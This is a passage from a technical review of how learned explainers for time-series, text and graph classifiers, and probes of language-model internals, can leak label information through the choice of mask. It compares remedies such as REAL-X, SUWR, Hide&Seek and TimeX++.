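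However, f may not have used the whole pattern. On SeqComb-UV, it could count the rising trends in a series. Two rising trends would indicate one class, a single one would indicate another, and f would need to check for falling trends only if there were no rising ones. This rule is always right, but it ignores the falling trend in any series that has one of each. For such a series, an explainer that marked both trends would get full credit, while a faithful one would mark only the rising trend, which is half of the ground truth. FreqShapes has a similar redundancy, because two neighbouring spikes are enough to give both direction and spacing. Any inflation on these datasets would therefore come from marking more of the right pattern than f used, which is a much smaller fault than marking the wrong pattern.

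Leakage could more easily have inflated TimeX's results on the ECG dataset. The black box f had an F1 score of 0.915, and a real heartbeat contains many features that may correlate with a conduction fault. The dataset also has about 2,000 windows per person, so if windows from one person appear in both the training and test sets, f could partly be relying on features that identify the patient. TimeX might then score well by marking the QRS interval even though f relied on something else.

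But TimeX does not score especially well on ECG. Its AUPRC with a transformer is the lowest of its five results, and TimeX++ beats it by 0.188 without a retrained surrogate. If the true label were leading TimeX towards the QRS interval, TimeX should have had an advantage on ECG. The original CNN result of 0.784 is more compatible with inflation, but Liu and colleagues did not reproduce it.

Boiler is worth a similar check, because its occlusion score uses the true labels and its black box is the weakest of the three in that test, with an AUC of 0.887. An explainer with access to the true labels could improve f's predictions by hiding features that mislead it. TimeX has its largest lead over Dynamask on this dataset. But TimeX++ scores higher than TimeX at every level of occlusion, so a method can get such scores without a retrained surrogate.

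### What later papers do with the charge

In their August 2026 extension of TimeX++, Zheng and colleagues repeat the claim about error bars but do not test it. Their scores for TimeX and TimeX++ are the 2024 figures rounded to three decimals, including the duplicated occlusion results. Their new experiments are mostly about counterfactual explanations, which change a series until f predicts a different class. They no longer make the 2024 argument that the surrogate can learn to detect a signal for the true label, so the charge has less support than when it first appeared.

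Other researchers criticise TimeX or its relatives on different grounds. Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) object in *TimeSAE* that TimeX retrains a white-box model, which requires knowing f's structure and may not give consistent explanations. Their objection closely follows the other complaints in the TimeX++ paper but leaves out leakage. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *SHAPEX* that most explainers for time series, including many that train a stand-in model, find correlations instead of the causes of a prediction. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) complain in *Optimal Information Retention for Time-Series Explanations* that existing explanations include irrelevant patterns and miss important ones. A mask could have either fault because it encodes the class or because its selector trained badly.

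### The comparison that would settle it

A direct test would keep TimeX's selector, losses and black box the same and change only the predictor. One version would fine-tune the copy of f together with the selector, as TimeX does. Another would fine-tune the copy beforehand on random masks and f's outputs, then freeze it. A third would use f itself. Each version would need perhaps twenty training runs with different random seeds, because five folds give little evidence about stability.

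If joint training causes encoding, the TimeX version should have high fidelity on its own masks but do much worse under a version of EVAL-X trained on f's outputs. It should also have a lower AUPRC than the version with the pre-trained copy. If Liu and colleagues are right about the error bars, the TimeX version's results should also vary more between runs. The pre-trained copy also "re-optimizes" a white-box model, so if it does at least as well as f, retraining is harmless in itself and the problem comes from training the surrogate alongside the selector.

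Testing whether the true label influences TimeX's masks requires a black box f that is known to ignore the task's main signal. One could add a small shift to the first five readings of each FreqShapes series and train f on data where the shift indicates the class and the spikes are random, so that f learns to ignore the spikes. TimeX would then train on series where the spikes always match the true class but the shift matches it only 80% of the time. A surrogate that predicts f's output does best when the mask shows the shift, while one that predicts the true label does best when it shows the spikes. If TimeX's masks showed the spikes, the true label would probably be reaching TimeX other than through f.

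## Does the same failure occur with text, graphs and the internals of language models?

Encoding also occurs outside time series and images. Researchers described it in text classifiers in 2019, and others have since found it in networks that classify molecules and other graphs. Methods for studying the inside of a language model also train a second model on labels, and those labels can be misleading too, though usually no mask is involved.

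### Classifiers that select words

In 2016, Lei and colleagues proposed a text classifier made of two networks. A selector picks a few words from a review (the "rationale"), and a predictor classifies the review from those words alone. Both train together on the true label, and the pair is itself the classifier, so there is no separate black box. The selector reads the whole review, so any word can affect the prediction by changing which words the selector picks. The method is attractive because the words left out supposedly have no influence on the prediction, but that holds only for the predictor.

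Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call the resulting failure degeneration. In their example, the selector shows only the first word of every negative review and only the last word of every positive one. The rationale is short and predicts the label perfectly, so it meets the two usual requirements. They therefore add a third, comprehensiveness, which is that the leftover words should predict the label clearly worse than the selected ones:

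H(Y | leftover words) ≥ H(Y | selected words) + h

H is the remaining uncertainty about the label, and h is a margin the user sets. The first-word code fails this requirement because it leaves nearly all the informative words unselected.

Each selector could show about eight words, in four pieces, from a short review of a beer's appearance. To measure comprehensiveness, they trained a separate predictor on the remaining words.

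| Who picks the words | Accuracy from the selected words | Accuracy from the leftover words |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Ordinary selector | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Selector that first predicts the class | 87.0% | 85.8% |

A classifier that read every word was 87.1% accurate. The selector that first predicted the class nearly matched this with eight words, yet the words it left out were more informative than those left out by a random selection. Either it left out informative words, or the positions of the gaps revealed the class to the predictor trained on the remaining text. Both explanations would suggest that the selection was a code for the class. When Yu and colleagues also penalised this selector for leaving out informative words, accuracy from the remaining text fell to 73.6%, while accuracy from the selected words fell only to 85.3%. Ordinary training had therefore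 missed a much more faithful rationale of the same length.

The ordinary selector shows less sign of a code in this test, since the words it left out were less informative than those left out at random. But on a differently balanced version of the data, it tended to pick colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most of these reviews begin with the beer's colour, so a selector could use some colours to signal the positive class and others the negative one. The ordinary selector's accuracy was 76.4%, against 82.3% for a classifier with the full text. The colour words are only suggestive evidence of a code, because drinkers may really prefer some colours, and the experiment did not test for that.

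### Correlations that the data do not contain

A code can use words that have no relation to the label. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call a pattern trivial if it is independent of the label in the original data. A full stop is an example, since both positive and negative reviews contain it. But if the selector selects the full stop more often from positive reviews, the predictor can treat it as a sign of a positive review. Removing every misleading correlation from the dataset beforehand would not prevent this.

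Liu, Niu and colleagues' opening experiment is less convincing than their argument. They trained a selector only to keep its selections short and continuous, with no reward for prediction, so it picked about 10% of each review more or less at random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on them, but not on validation reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contain little sentiment. But this selector had no incentive to encode anything, so the first predictor had probably memorised its training fragments. Memorised patterns of this kind can still start a code in joint training.

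Liu, Niu and colleagues also trained an attacker, a third network that picks words from a review to make the predictor output the wrong class. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick the full stop from a negative review. The attacks usually succeeded against ordinary rationale models. An attack could also succeed when the predictor has learned no such shortcut, because a negative review may contain some real praise. They then trained the predictor to favour neither class when given the attacker's selections, and the attacks' success rate fell to about 50%. This drop was almost inevitable, because the training optimised for nearly the same thing that the test measured.

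The overlap between the rationales and the words that people had marked is better evidence. The change in training raised the F1 score for this overlap in all nine comparisons on beer reviews, by up to 9.0 points, although each comparison used a single random seed. For hotel reviews about service, F1 rose from 33.5% to 47.1% while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%. A rationale model can therefore classify almost every review correctly even when its rationale is poor.

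### The information bottleneck on graphs

For graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds, an explanation is usually a subgraph, meaning a few of the nodes and edges. Many explainers are based on the graph information bottleneck. For a graph G with label Y, this objective looks for a subgraph G′ that minimises

I(G; G′) + α H(Y | G′)

while keeping the expected number of edges below a limit. The mutual information I(G; G′) is small when the subgraph reveals little about the rest of the graph. H(Y | G′) is small when the subgraph predicts the label well, and α sets the balance.

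Huang, Shirani and Luo (2023) prove in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* that this objective has a trivial solution, which they describe as signalling, the word the TimeX++ paper later used. The theorem covers any task in which the best guess at the class captures everything the graph reveals about the label, including every task with a deterministic label. For each task it covers, there is an optimal explainer whose output depends on the graph only through its class, so the user learns nothing beyond the prediction.

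Replacing any optimal explainer's output for a graph with a random draw from its outputs for graphs of the same class cannot make the objective worse. The new output predicts the label as well as the old one, because the label depends only on the class. It also contains no more information about the graph than the old output, and often less.

Sometimes it gets strictly better. In MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, the groups NO₂ and NH₂ can each make a molecule mutagenic. Suppose that half of the molecules are mutagenic, that each of those has exactly one of the two groups with equal probability, and that every molecule in the set contains a carbon–carbon bond. With α = 2, the scores in bits are:

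| Explanation | I(G; G′) | H(Y given G′) | Objective (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NO₂ or NH₂ group, or nothing if there is neither | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| A carbon–carbon bond if mutagenic, otherwise nothing | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Always nothing | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |

The faithful explanation scores worse because it also reveals which group the molecule has. A chemist would want to know this, but the objective penalizes it.

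The theorem has a gap when applied to real explainers. A random draw from another graph's explanation may not be part of the graph being explained, and the objective as written limits only the size of G′. A real code needs pieces that the graphs share, like the carbon bond. Widely used explainers such as GNNExplainer and PGExplainer also replace H(Y | G′) with a loss on the original model's output f(G′). Their designers did this to save computation, but it also prevents a new predictor from learning the code. Huang, Shirani and Luo recommend this loss for that reason. But they compare f(G′) with the correct label, so when f misclassifies a graph, the loss rewards a subgraph for which f predicts the correct label, and that subgraph would not explain the mistake.

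### Self-explaining graph networks

A self-explaining graph network has the same structure as a rationale model. An extractor selects a subgraph, a classifier predicts the label from it, and both train together on the true label. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) formalise the outputs of such networks as "trivial explanations" in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*. These match a stricter standard of explanation for some tasks, but in general they are less informative and can conflict with common notions of faithfulness.

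A year later, *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) proved that five published designs can reach the lowest possible error while using uninformative nodes as explanations. The proof uses an anchor set, which contains one node for each class, all of them present in every graph. Because these nodes are always present, their presence carries no information about the label. But the extractor can select the node assigned to the correct class, and the classifier can infer the class from that selection. The proof shows only that such a solution exists, so training might still find a faithful one.

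Their simplest dataset has graphs of red and blue nodes, and the label is whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Each graph also contains one green and one violet node, connected to nothing. An extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then show the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node if there are not. The user sees a green or violet node as the reason for a decision that depended only on the red and blue nodes.

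Azzolin and colleagues first tested whether real networks can learn such codes by adding a loss that rewarded the extractor for selecting particular irrelevant nodes, such as background pixels for handwritten digits and punctuation for film reviews. In 11 of 12 combinations of design and dataset, the explanations matched the intended ones with an F1 of at least 92%. Accuracy barely fell, and it sometimes improved. On the digits, a design called DIR was 41.8% accurate with ordinary training and 94.7% when it encoded the digit in background pixels. A code can help because selecting the relevant nodes can be hard to learn, and with a code the extractor can classify the input itself and pass on the result.

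The codes also appeared without planting. In this experiment, Azzolin and colleagues used each design's normal loss but chose settings that favoured small explanations:

| Design | Data | Accuracy | What the explanations showed | Flagged by EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN | Coloured nodes | 98.9% | Green and violet nodes | 86.8% |
| SMGNN | Digits | 86.8% | Background pixels | 99.5% |
| DIR | Film reviews | 82.5% | Punctuation and common function words | 49.5% |
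| GSAT | Digits | 94.7% | The digit | 2.4% |
| SMGNN | Film reviews | 83.0% | Emotional words | 4.3% |
| GSAT | Film reviews | 84.0% | The whole review | 0.0% |

SMGNN encoded the digits but gave sensible explanations for the reviews, so the design alone does not determine the outcome. The pressure for short explanations seems to matter. When the researchers cut the share of nodes that DIR could show for the film reviews from 60% to 10%, its accuracy fell by only about two points. GSAT avoided using a code on the reviews by not selecting at all.

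The last column comes from their own test, the extension sufficiency test (EST). It keeps the explanation, deletes various parts of the rest of the graph, and runs the whole network again, including the extractor. If the prediction changes, the explanation left out something the network used. Suppose a graph has five red nodes and three blue ones, so the explanation is the green node. Deleting three red nodes leaves blue in the majority, and the prediction flips even though the green node is still there. A cruder test that deletes everything except the green node would miss the code. With no red or blue nodes left, blue still does not outnumber red, so the prediction would stay the same.

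With 50 deletions per graph, EST flagged between 48% and 100% of the planted explanations. Two older tests flagged none of them for SMGNN on the coloured nodes. EST can wrongly flag an explanation when a deletion produces an unfamiliar graph, and it cannot detect irrelevant nodes included alongside the relevant ones. A zero for GSAT on the reviews therefore means only that nothing was missing from its explanations.

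### What a probe learns from its labels

A language model turns each word of a text into a vector of numbers at every layer. Researchers study these vectors with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of the word from its vector, such as whether it is a noun or a verb. They keep the language model frozen and train only the probe, using labels from human annotators as the target. If the probe predicts well, researchers often conclude that the model represents the property.

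But the probe might have learned the property itself. As long as a word's vector identifies the word, a flexible probe can memorise that "dog" is usually a noun, even if the model doesn't use parts of speech. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can memorise. In its control task, every word gets one of 45 tags at random and has the same tag in every sentence. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

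They applied this to the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate at the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have got most of its accuracy by memorising. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may make individual words easier to identify. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity.

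A probe can score high on the control task without being at fault. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that the paper's other experiments had found to be highly selective still got 74.48% of the random tags right. The paper questions the assumption that random labels rule out any contribution from the model's vectors. The vectors identify the words, and the probe needs that information to match each word to its tag. Choosing the simplest probe does not solve the problem either, since *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that one can game accuracy or simplicity when either is the only criterion.

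*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, still presents control tasks as a baseline. They work best when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when transplanted. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, which only a probe that detects position can learn. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC on a LLaMA model and 0.263 on a Qwen model, so they must have learned something besides position.

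### Information that a model holds but does not need

Even a perfectly selective probe may find information that the model never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense could not help these networks, because it was the same in every example. They trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both groups for tense.

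The probes did about equally well with both kinds of training. For one design, accuracy was 82.8% when training did not require tense and 82.9% with ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes could not have relied on memorised words, because the words that indicated tense in their training sentences did not appear in their test sentences. Automatic rules sorted the sentences by tense and agreed with the original labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences were probably included by mistake. These few seem unlikely to have made the two groups so similar.

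Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random word vectors, accuracy at detecting tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1% for the simplest design. It stayed above 50%, so the networks also learned something about tense during their own training.

The same could happen in the hospital example. The black box f ignores the spike, but its internal vectors may still contain it, and a probe trained on diagnoses could then use it. A researcher who concluded from the probe that f relies on the spike would make the same mistake as one who trained a surrogate on the true label.

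### Alignment maps that fit random networks

One response is to change the internal state and see whether the output changes as expected. Causal abstraction does this to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. For example, the sentence "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" should end with "Juana". A simple algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. If a network works this way, some part of its internal state should record the result of that check. Replacing that part with the same part from a sentence where the first person named is the giver should make the network output "Kristi".

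The relevant part is rarely a single neuron, so researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the network's internal state into new coordinates. A few of these coordinates stand for the algorithm's variable. Researchers swap them between two sentences, convert back and run the rest of the frozen network. They train the map to make the network's output match what the algorithm would give after the swap, then report how often the two match on new pairs of sentences.

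Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a sufficiently flexible map makes this test meaningless. They prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a perfect map exists for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task. One assumption is that each layer preserves all the information about the input. The map can then compute the algorithm's variable from the internal state, even if the network never computed it, and after the swap the map can build a new state that makes the remaining layers produce the right name.

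A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn, so they trained some on Pythia, a family of open language models. Flexible maps matched the algorithm 100% of the time on untrained models with random weights. They also matched it closely throughout the training of a 410-million-parameter model, although the model began to master the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the coordinates, came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

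In a small network that compared pairs of numbers, the flexible maps failed to fit an algorithm that stores the first input, scoring about 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspect that these maps were still too small. They also note that restricting the map to linear functions avoids the trivial result but assumes that the network stores information linearly, which may be false. As with probes, no general rule determines how much flexibility is too much. Trying the same map on a random network at least shows how much of the score the map can produce by itself.

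### Descriptions of activations in words

A more recent approach uses a second language model, the verbaliser, to describe a target model's internal state in words. Researchers copy activations (the internal vectors) from the target into the verbaliser and ask it questions about them. Some methods train the verbaliser for this. A description is useful for studying the target only if it conveys something about the target that the verbaliser could not have worked out for itself.

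Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked this by giving the verbaliser the target's input text instead of its activations. Performance should have dropped if the questions required information about the target. On some existing tests it did not, so those tests cannot show that the descriptions reveal anything about the target. The activations may still contain such information, and some verbaliser might be able to report it.

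Suppose the target model wrongly treats Sydney as the capital of Australia. Its activations show that the text is about Australia's capital, and the verbaliser, which has learned the correct answer, outputs "Canberra". A test that marks this as correct would reward the verbaliser for failing to report the target's mistake, much as accuracy rewards a surrogate that corrects a black box's errors. A better test would use questions that the two models answer differently.

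### Where the analogy with masks fails

Rationale models and self-explaining graph networks can fail in the same way as L2X, although they have no separate black box. Their predictor uses the code, so the explanation is faithful to the predictor but not to the classifier as a whole. Training on the true label is not a fault in these models, because their purpose is to predict it.

A probe takes its input vector from a frozen model. Nothing before the probe adapts to it, and there is no mask to carry a code, so labels can reach the probe only through its own training. This makes the problem easier to control. Testing the probe on words it never saw in training removes the benefit of memorising words, whereas testing L2X on new images leaves its code intact.

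A probe can also provide useful information about a model's vectors. If it can detect tense in sentences with unfamiliar words, the vectors contain information about tense, whether or not the model uses it. An arbitrary pixel that an explainer uses to encode a digit reveals nothing comparable about the black box. Unused information may also matter later, such as when further training teaches the model to use it. However, the probe's accuracy should not be treated as evidence of what the model relies on.

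Alignment maps are closer to selectors, because they change what the rest of the network receives. The later layers are frozen, but the map can learn which internal states make them produce a given output, much as a selector trained against f can exploit f's odd responses to blanks. The map can also construct an entirely new internal state, while a selector can only hide parts of a real input.

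## How can an explainer be built so that it does not leak?

Encoding requires a selector that receives enough of the input to infer the answer, and a trained network that can learn to recover the answer from the mask. L2X and INVASE have both. Most remedies remove one of them or make the mask harder to recognise. The table compares these designs, including SUWR, from Oosterhuis and colleagues, and TimePNS, from Ma and colleagues.

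| Method | What predicts from the masked input | What that predictor trains on | What the selector sees | What replaces hidden features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X, INVASE | a surrogate | the selector's masks | the whole input | a fixed value |
| REAL-X | a surrogate | random masks | the whole input | a fixed value |
| SUWR | a surrogate | the selector's masks | only the features already shown | a "hidden" marker |
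| Hide&Seek | a surrogate | the selector's masks | the whole input | random draws from the data |
| TimeX++ | f | nothing, since f stays frozen | the whole input | the output of a trained generator |
| TimePNS | f | nothing, since f stays frozen | the whole input | random noise |

Keeping out the true label Y is a separate matter. Every surrogate in the table can train on either Y or the model's output f(X), but only f(X) is suitable for explaining f.

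### Training the predictor on random masks

REAL-X, from Jethani and colleagues, changes one thing about the objective that INVASE uses. The predictor q learns to maximise the average of

log q(y | m(x, r))

where r is a random mask that shows each feature with probability 0.5. The selector learns to maximise the average of

log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ × (number of features shown)

where s is the selector's own mask. Training on the selector's masks never updates q. The two networks can train side by side, or the predictor can finish first, and Jethani and colleagues got similar results both ways.

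Training the predictor on random masks stops a code from forming, because whether a random mask shows reading 1 does not depend on the diagnosis. The predictor therefore never learns to treat the mere visibility of reading 1 as a sign of arrhythmia. If the voltage at reading 1 is uninformative, showing it does not improve the prediction and adds to the penalty.

On handwritten digits, REAL-X's accuracy fell 7 points, from 93.8% with its own predictor to 86.7% under EVAL-X, the evaluator trained on random masks. Accuracy fell 36 points for BASE-X, the jointly trained control. Two radiologists ranked explanations of chest X-rays and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 out of four, ahead of BASE-X at 2.29. On the three synthetic datasets with a control flow feature, REAL-X selected that feature every time. It also found 94% to 98% of the relevant features, while the jointly trained methods found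 76% to 86%.

The EVAL-X scores are slightly biased toward REAL-X, because EVAL-X is trained in exactly the same way as REAL-X's predictor. The radiologists' ranking does not have this bias, and neither do the separate models that Jethani and colleagues trained for every possible mask on the synthetic data. REAL-X also ranked first on all three synthetic datasets when scored with those models. On dataset 1, REAL-X's AUC was 0.798, against 0.773 for the next best method.

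However, REAL-X selects more irrelevant features than INVASE. They made up 10.7%, 6.3% and 2.6% of its selections on the three datasets, compared with 1.3%, 3.1% and 1.1% for INVASE. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to requiring the predictor to do well on random selections. With 100 readings there are about 10³⁰ possible masks, and a predictor that handles some of them badly will mislead the selector. The size of the problem is uncertain. On data generated like dataset 1, Ellinson and colleagues found that 15% of REAL-X's selections were irrelevant, and Oosterhuis and colleagues found 42%.

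A subtler leak remains because the selector still reads the whole input. In the three-feature example from Puli and colleagues, c determines whether the label follows a or b. With an ideal predictor, showing c as well as the relevant feature raises the average log-probability by only 0.116, so REAL-X does better by leaving out c whenever the penalty per feature is higher than that. Jethani and colleagues tried penalties from 0.05 to 0.25 on their synthetic data and settled on 0.05 or 0.1, though the threshold there would be different. In the example, the selector uses c to pick a feature that points to the right class and then hides c, even though the predictor has learned no code. This helps explain why REAL-X exceeded the limit for leak-free selectors in one test and why STRIPE-X flagged REAL-X in another. The distribution-aware methods SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL also depend on a predictor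 trained on random masks, but they score features instead of training a selector to choose a small set.

### Choosing features without looking ahead

Oosterhuis and colleagues remove the selector's access to the hidden values. Their method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), builds the mask in steps. No features are visible at first. At each step, the selector receives only the visible values and outputs a probability of stopping. If it does not stop, it picks one or more features to show. A feature stays visible once shown. After at most T steps, the predictor classifies the input from the visible features.

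In the three-feature example, SUWR can show c for every input, then show a if c is 1 or b if c is 0. It cannot use c to choose between a and b without showing c, because it can access the value of c only by showing it.

The proof that SUWR does not leak follows the same steps. The probabilities for the first choice are the same for every input. Each later choice depends only on values that are already visible, and all of these remain in the final mask. The probability of ending with a particular mask therefore depends only on the values in that mask. Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for avoiding leakage. It also makes joint training safe, because if the choice of features adds nothing to what their values reveal, the surrogate has no code to learn from the selector's masks.

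The explainer has to make its first choice without looking at any feature values. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that no leak-free alternative exists when a mask may show only one feature and every combination of feature values can occur. Suppose the probability of showing feature 1 rose with the value of feature 1. The probabilities for all the features must add up to 1, so the probability of showing some other feature would have to fall. That probability would then depend on the value of feature 1, which is hidden when the other feature is shown, so the explainer would leak. Under these conditions, any explainer that picks a different single feature for different inputs must therefore leak, at least in the strict sense. Oosterhuis and colleagues also conjecture that SUWR can reproduce every leak-free selector when all combinations of values are possible.

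SUWR cannot see a reading before selecting it, so the hospital's masks would be longer. Suppose the 13-reading spike can occur anywhere in a recording, and one reading from it is enough to recognise it. SUWR could show readings 13, 26, 39 and so on until it hits the spike, which takes at most seven tries. Up to six flat readings would then stay in the mask. They are a true part of how the predictor reached its answer, since they ruled out a spike in those places, but a cardiologist might wonder why they are there. Seeing the order of the steps would help, and Oosterhuis and colleagues present that order as an explanation in its own right. For a photograph of a sandal, for example, it shows that the prediction was already right after three patches and that SUWR revealed more before stopping.

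In their test with ten binary features, where L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all did better than a leak-free selector can, SUWR stayed within the limit and close to it. They then used six synthetic datasets, three of them with a control flow feature. SUWR found at least 97% of the relevant features on each and always showed the control flow feature. On the dataset that resembles dataset 1 above, the AUC figures were:

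| Selector | AUC | Irrelevant share of the features shown |
|---|---|---|
| None, all features visible | 0.558 | 64% |
| Exactly the relevant features | 0.818 | 0% |
| SUWR | 0.810 | 20% |
| INVASE | 0.792 | 10% |
| REAL-X | 0.748 | 42% |

SUWR predicts almost as well as a selector that knows the right features, though it selects more irrelevant features than INVASE does. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that the other methods predict less well on new data because leakage gives them more ways to overfit. That would fit the results, but the researchers do not test this explanation separately.

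They also compared SUWR with a method that shows the same positions in every image. On small photographs of clothing, SUWR did better with six patches of nine pixels each than the fixed selection did with ten patches. On handwritten digits, its advantage was marginal once more than about 30 pixels were shown.

SUWR's computation comes mainly from running the selector once per step, so choosing a mask of 13 readings one at a time takes 13 passes, where INVASE needs one. Showing several readings per step would reduce the number of passes. A more basic limit is that SUWR's guarantee, that the mask contains everything the predictor used, applies to its own predictor and not to f. Explaining the hospital's network would require training the predictor on f's outputs and then measuring its fidelity, and even then the predictor could match most of those outputs while relying on different features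 from f.

### Redrawing the hidden values

Hide&Seek, from Ellinson and colleagues, keeps joint training and lets the selector see everything, but tries to make the mask invisible to the surrogate. A network called Hide gives each feature a weight m between 0 and 1, and a network called Seek predicts the class from

z = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x̂

where each value in x̂ is a random draw from the data. The loss is the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the average weight. The penalty starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, so that the networks learn to predict before they have to economise.

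The café example shows why random draws help. The code there depended on the surrogate detecting that the temperature was hidden and treating the day as "warm". With random draws, an ordinary temperature replaces the hidden one. If half of all days are warm, half of the hidden warm days will now appear cold. The surrogate would then use the wrong rule on a quarter of all days, so hiding the temperature would make its predictions less accurate.

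Ellinson and colleagues go further and argue that leakage is impossible under ideal conditions, namely a binary mask and hidden values drawn from their distribution given the visible ones. For a set S of visible features,

p(z) = p(x_S) × p(x̂_hidden | x_S) = p(x)

The filled-in inputs then have the same distribution as real ones, so the surrogate cannot tell which values are replacements.

This is correct if S is fixed in advance. But a selector chooses S after seeing the input, and the choice can distort the distribution of z. The ten-value example is a counterexample. The values are independent, so fair coin tosses are ideal replacements. The selector shows a +1 when Y is 0 and a −1 when Y is 1, choosing at random among the suitable positions. Coin tosses then replace the other nine values. After this replacement, inputs contain an average of 5.5 values of +1 in class 0 and 4.5 in class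 1. A surrogate that predicts 0 when more than five values are +1, predicts 1 when fewer than five are, and guesses otherwise is right about 62% of the time. Without leakage it could do no better than 50%, since the mask almost never shows the fourth value. If the selector always shows the earliest suitable position instead, the surrogate can reach about 75% by reading only position 1.

The leak is real but not very profitable. In this example an honest mask that shows the fourth value is always right and costs no more. The version in which Y depends on the product of three values gives the code a better chance, because the honest mask is longer. Suppose each visible value costs 0.25, and the selector shows the value in position 1 only when its sign matches the class:

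| Mask | Score with zeros as filler | Score with redrawn values |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, three values | −0.750 | −0.750 |
| Nothing shown | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Best code described here | −0.125 | −0.687 |

With zeros, the best code is the earlier one that shows an arbitrary value for one class and nothing for the other. Redrawing reduces its advantage from 0.568 to 0.006. Training might never find a gain this small, which may be why Hide&Seek does well in practice even though the proof fails.

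Ellinson and colleagues come close to acknowledging the gap. They also tried filling in values with "knockoffs", artificial features built to be statistically interchangeable with the real ones, and noted that the two are no longer interchangeable when the selector's choice depends on the data. But they do not apply this objection to their own argument, and conclude that leakage is "theoretically impossible" for the ideal version.

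The version Hide&Seek uses departs from the ideal in two ways. It draws each feature separately, ignoring correlations, and its weights are not binary. Partial weights can leak a feature's value. If a feature is either +1 or −1 and has a weight of 0.1, the four combinations of value and replacement give four different results (1, −0.8, 0.8 and −1), so the surrogate can always recover the original value. Yet Hide&Seek would not count this feature as important, because its weight is not above 0.5, and the penalty favours an even smaller weight. The synthetic tests could not have revealed this problem because they used continuous features, whose values the noise does obscure.

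On those tests, Hide&Seek found 97% to 100% of the relevant features, and at most 4% of its selections were irrelevant. It still showed the switch feature more than 99.4% of the time at every correlation tested, up to 0.9. This is good evidence that it does not use one kind of code, leaving out a switch feature. Hide&Seek took about 5 seconds to train and produce explanations, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

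The results were weaker on credit card customers' bills and payments, features that are highly correlated. On one task without a switch feature, Hide&Seek found 67% of the relevant features and 26% of its selections were irrelevant, while INVASE made no mistakes. On the three tasks with a switch feature, Hide&Seek had the best balance of the two measures, but 28% to 39% of its selections were irrelevant. Drawing each feature separately creates combinations of values that no real customer could have, which may partly explain the weaker results. Knockoffs preserve correlations, but they did no better on the synthetic data.

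### Filling the gaps and asking f

A frozen network cannot learn a code, so one could return to f as the predictor and solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs by other means. This is the approach of TimeX++. Its selector outputs a binary mask M, and a second network, the generator, turns the mask and the series into a complete new series X̃ = Ψ(M, X). Then f classifies X̃. Liu and colleagues train the selector and generator to minimise

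L = L_LC + α L_M + β (L_KL + L_dr)

L_LC is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between f(X) and f(X̃), so the target is f's output, not Y. L_M shapes the mask, much as in TimeX. L_KL measures how far the generated series are from the distribution of real ones. L_dr is the average squared difference between X̃ and a reference series that keeps the visible readings and fills the rest with random noise.

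The generator receives the whole series, including the readings that the mask is supposed to hide, so it could ignore the mask and copy X. The copy would be perfectly realistic and f would return its original prediction, so L_KL and L_LC would both be at their minimum whatever the mask showed. Only L_dr penalizes copying. Suppose the readings have a variance of 1 and the mask hides 87 of 100. The generator cannot predict the noise, so its best output for each hidden reading is the average, which gives an L_dr of 0.87. Copying the hidden readings raises L_dr to 1.74.

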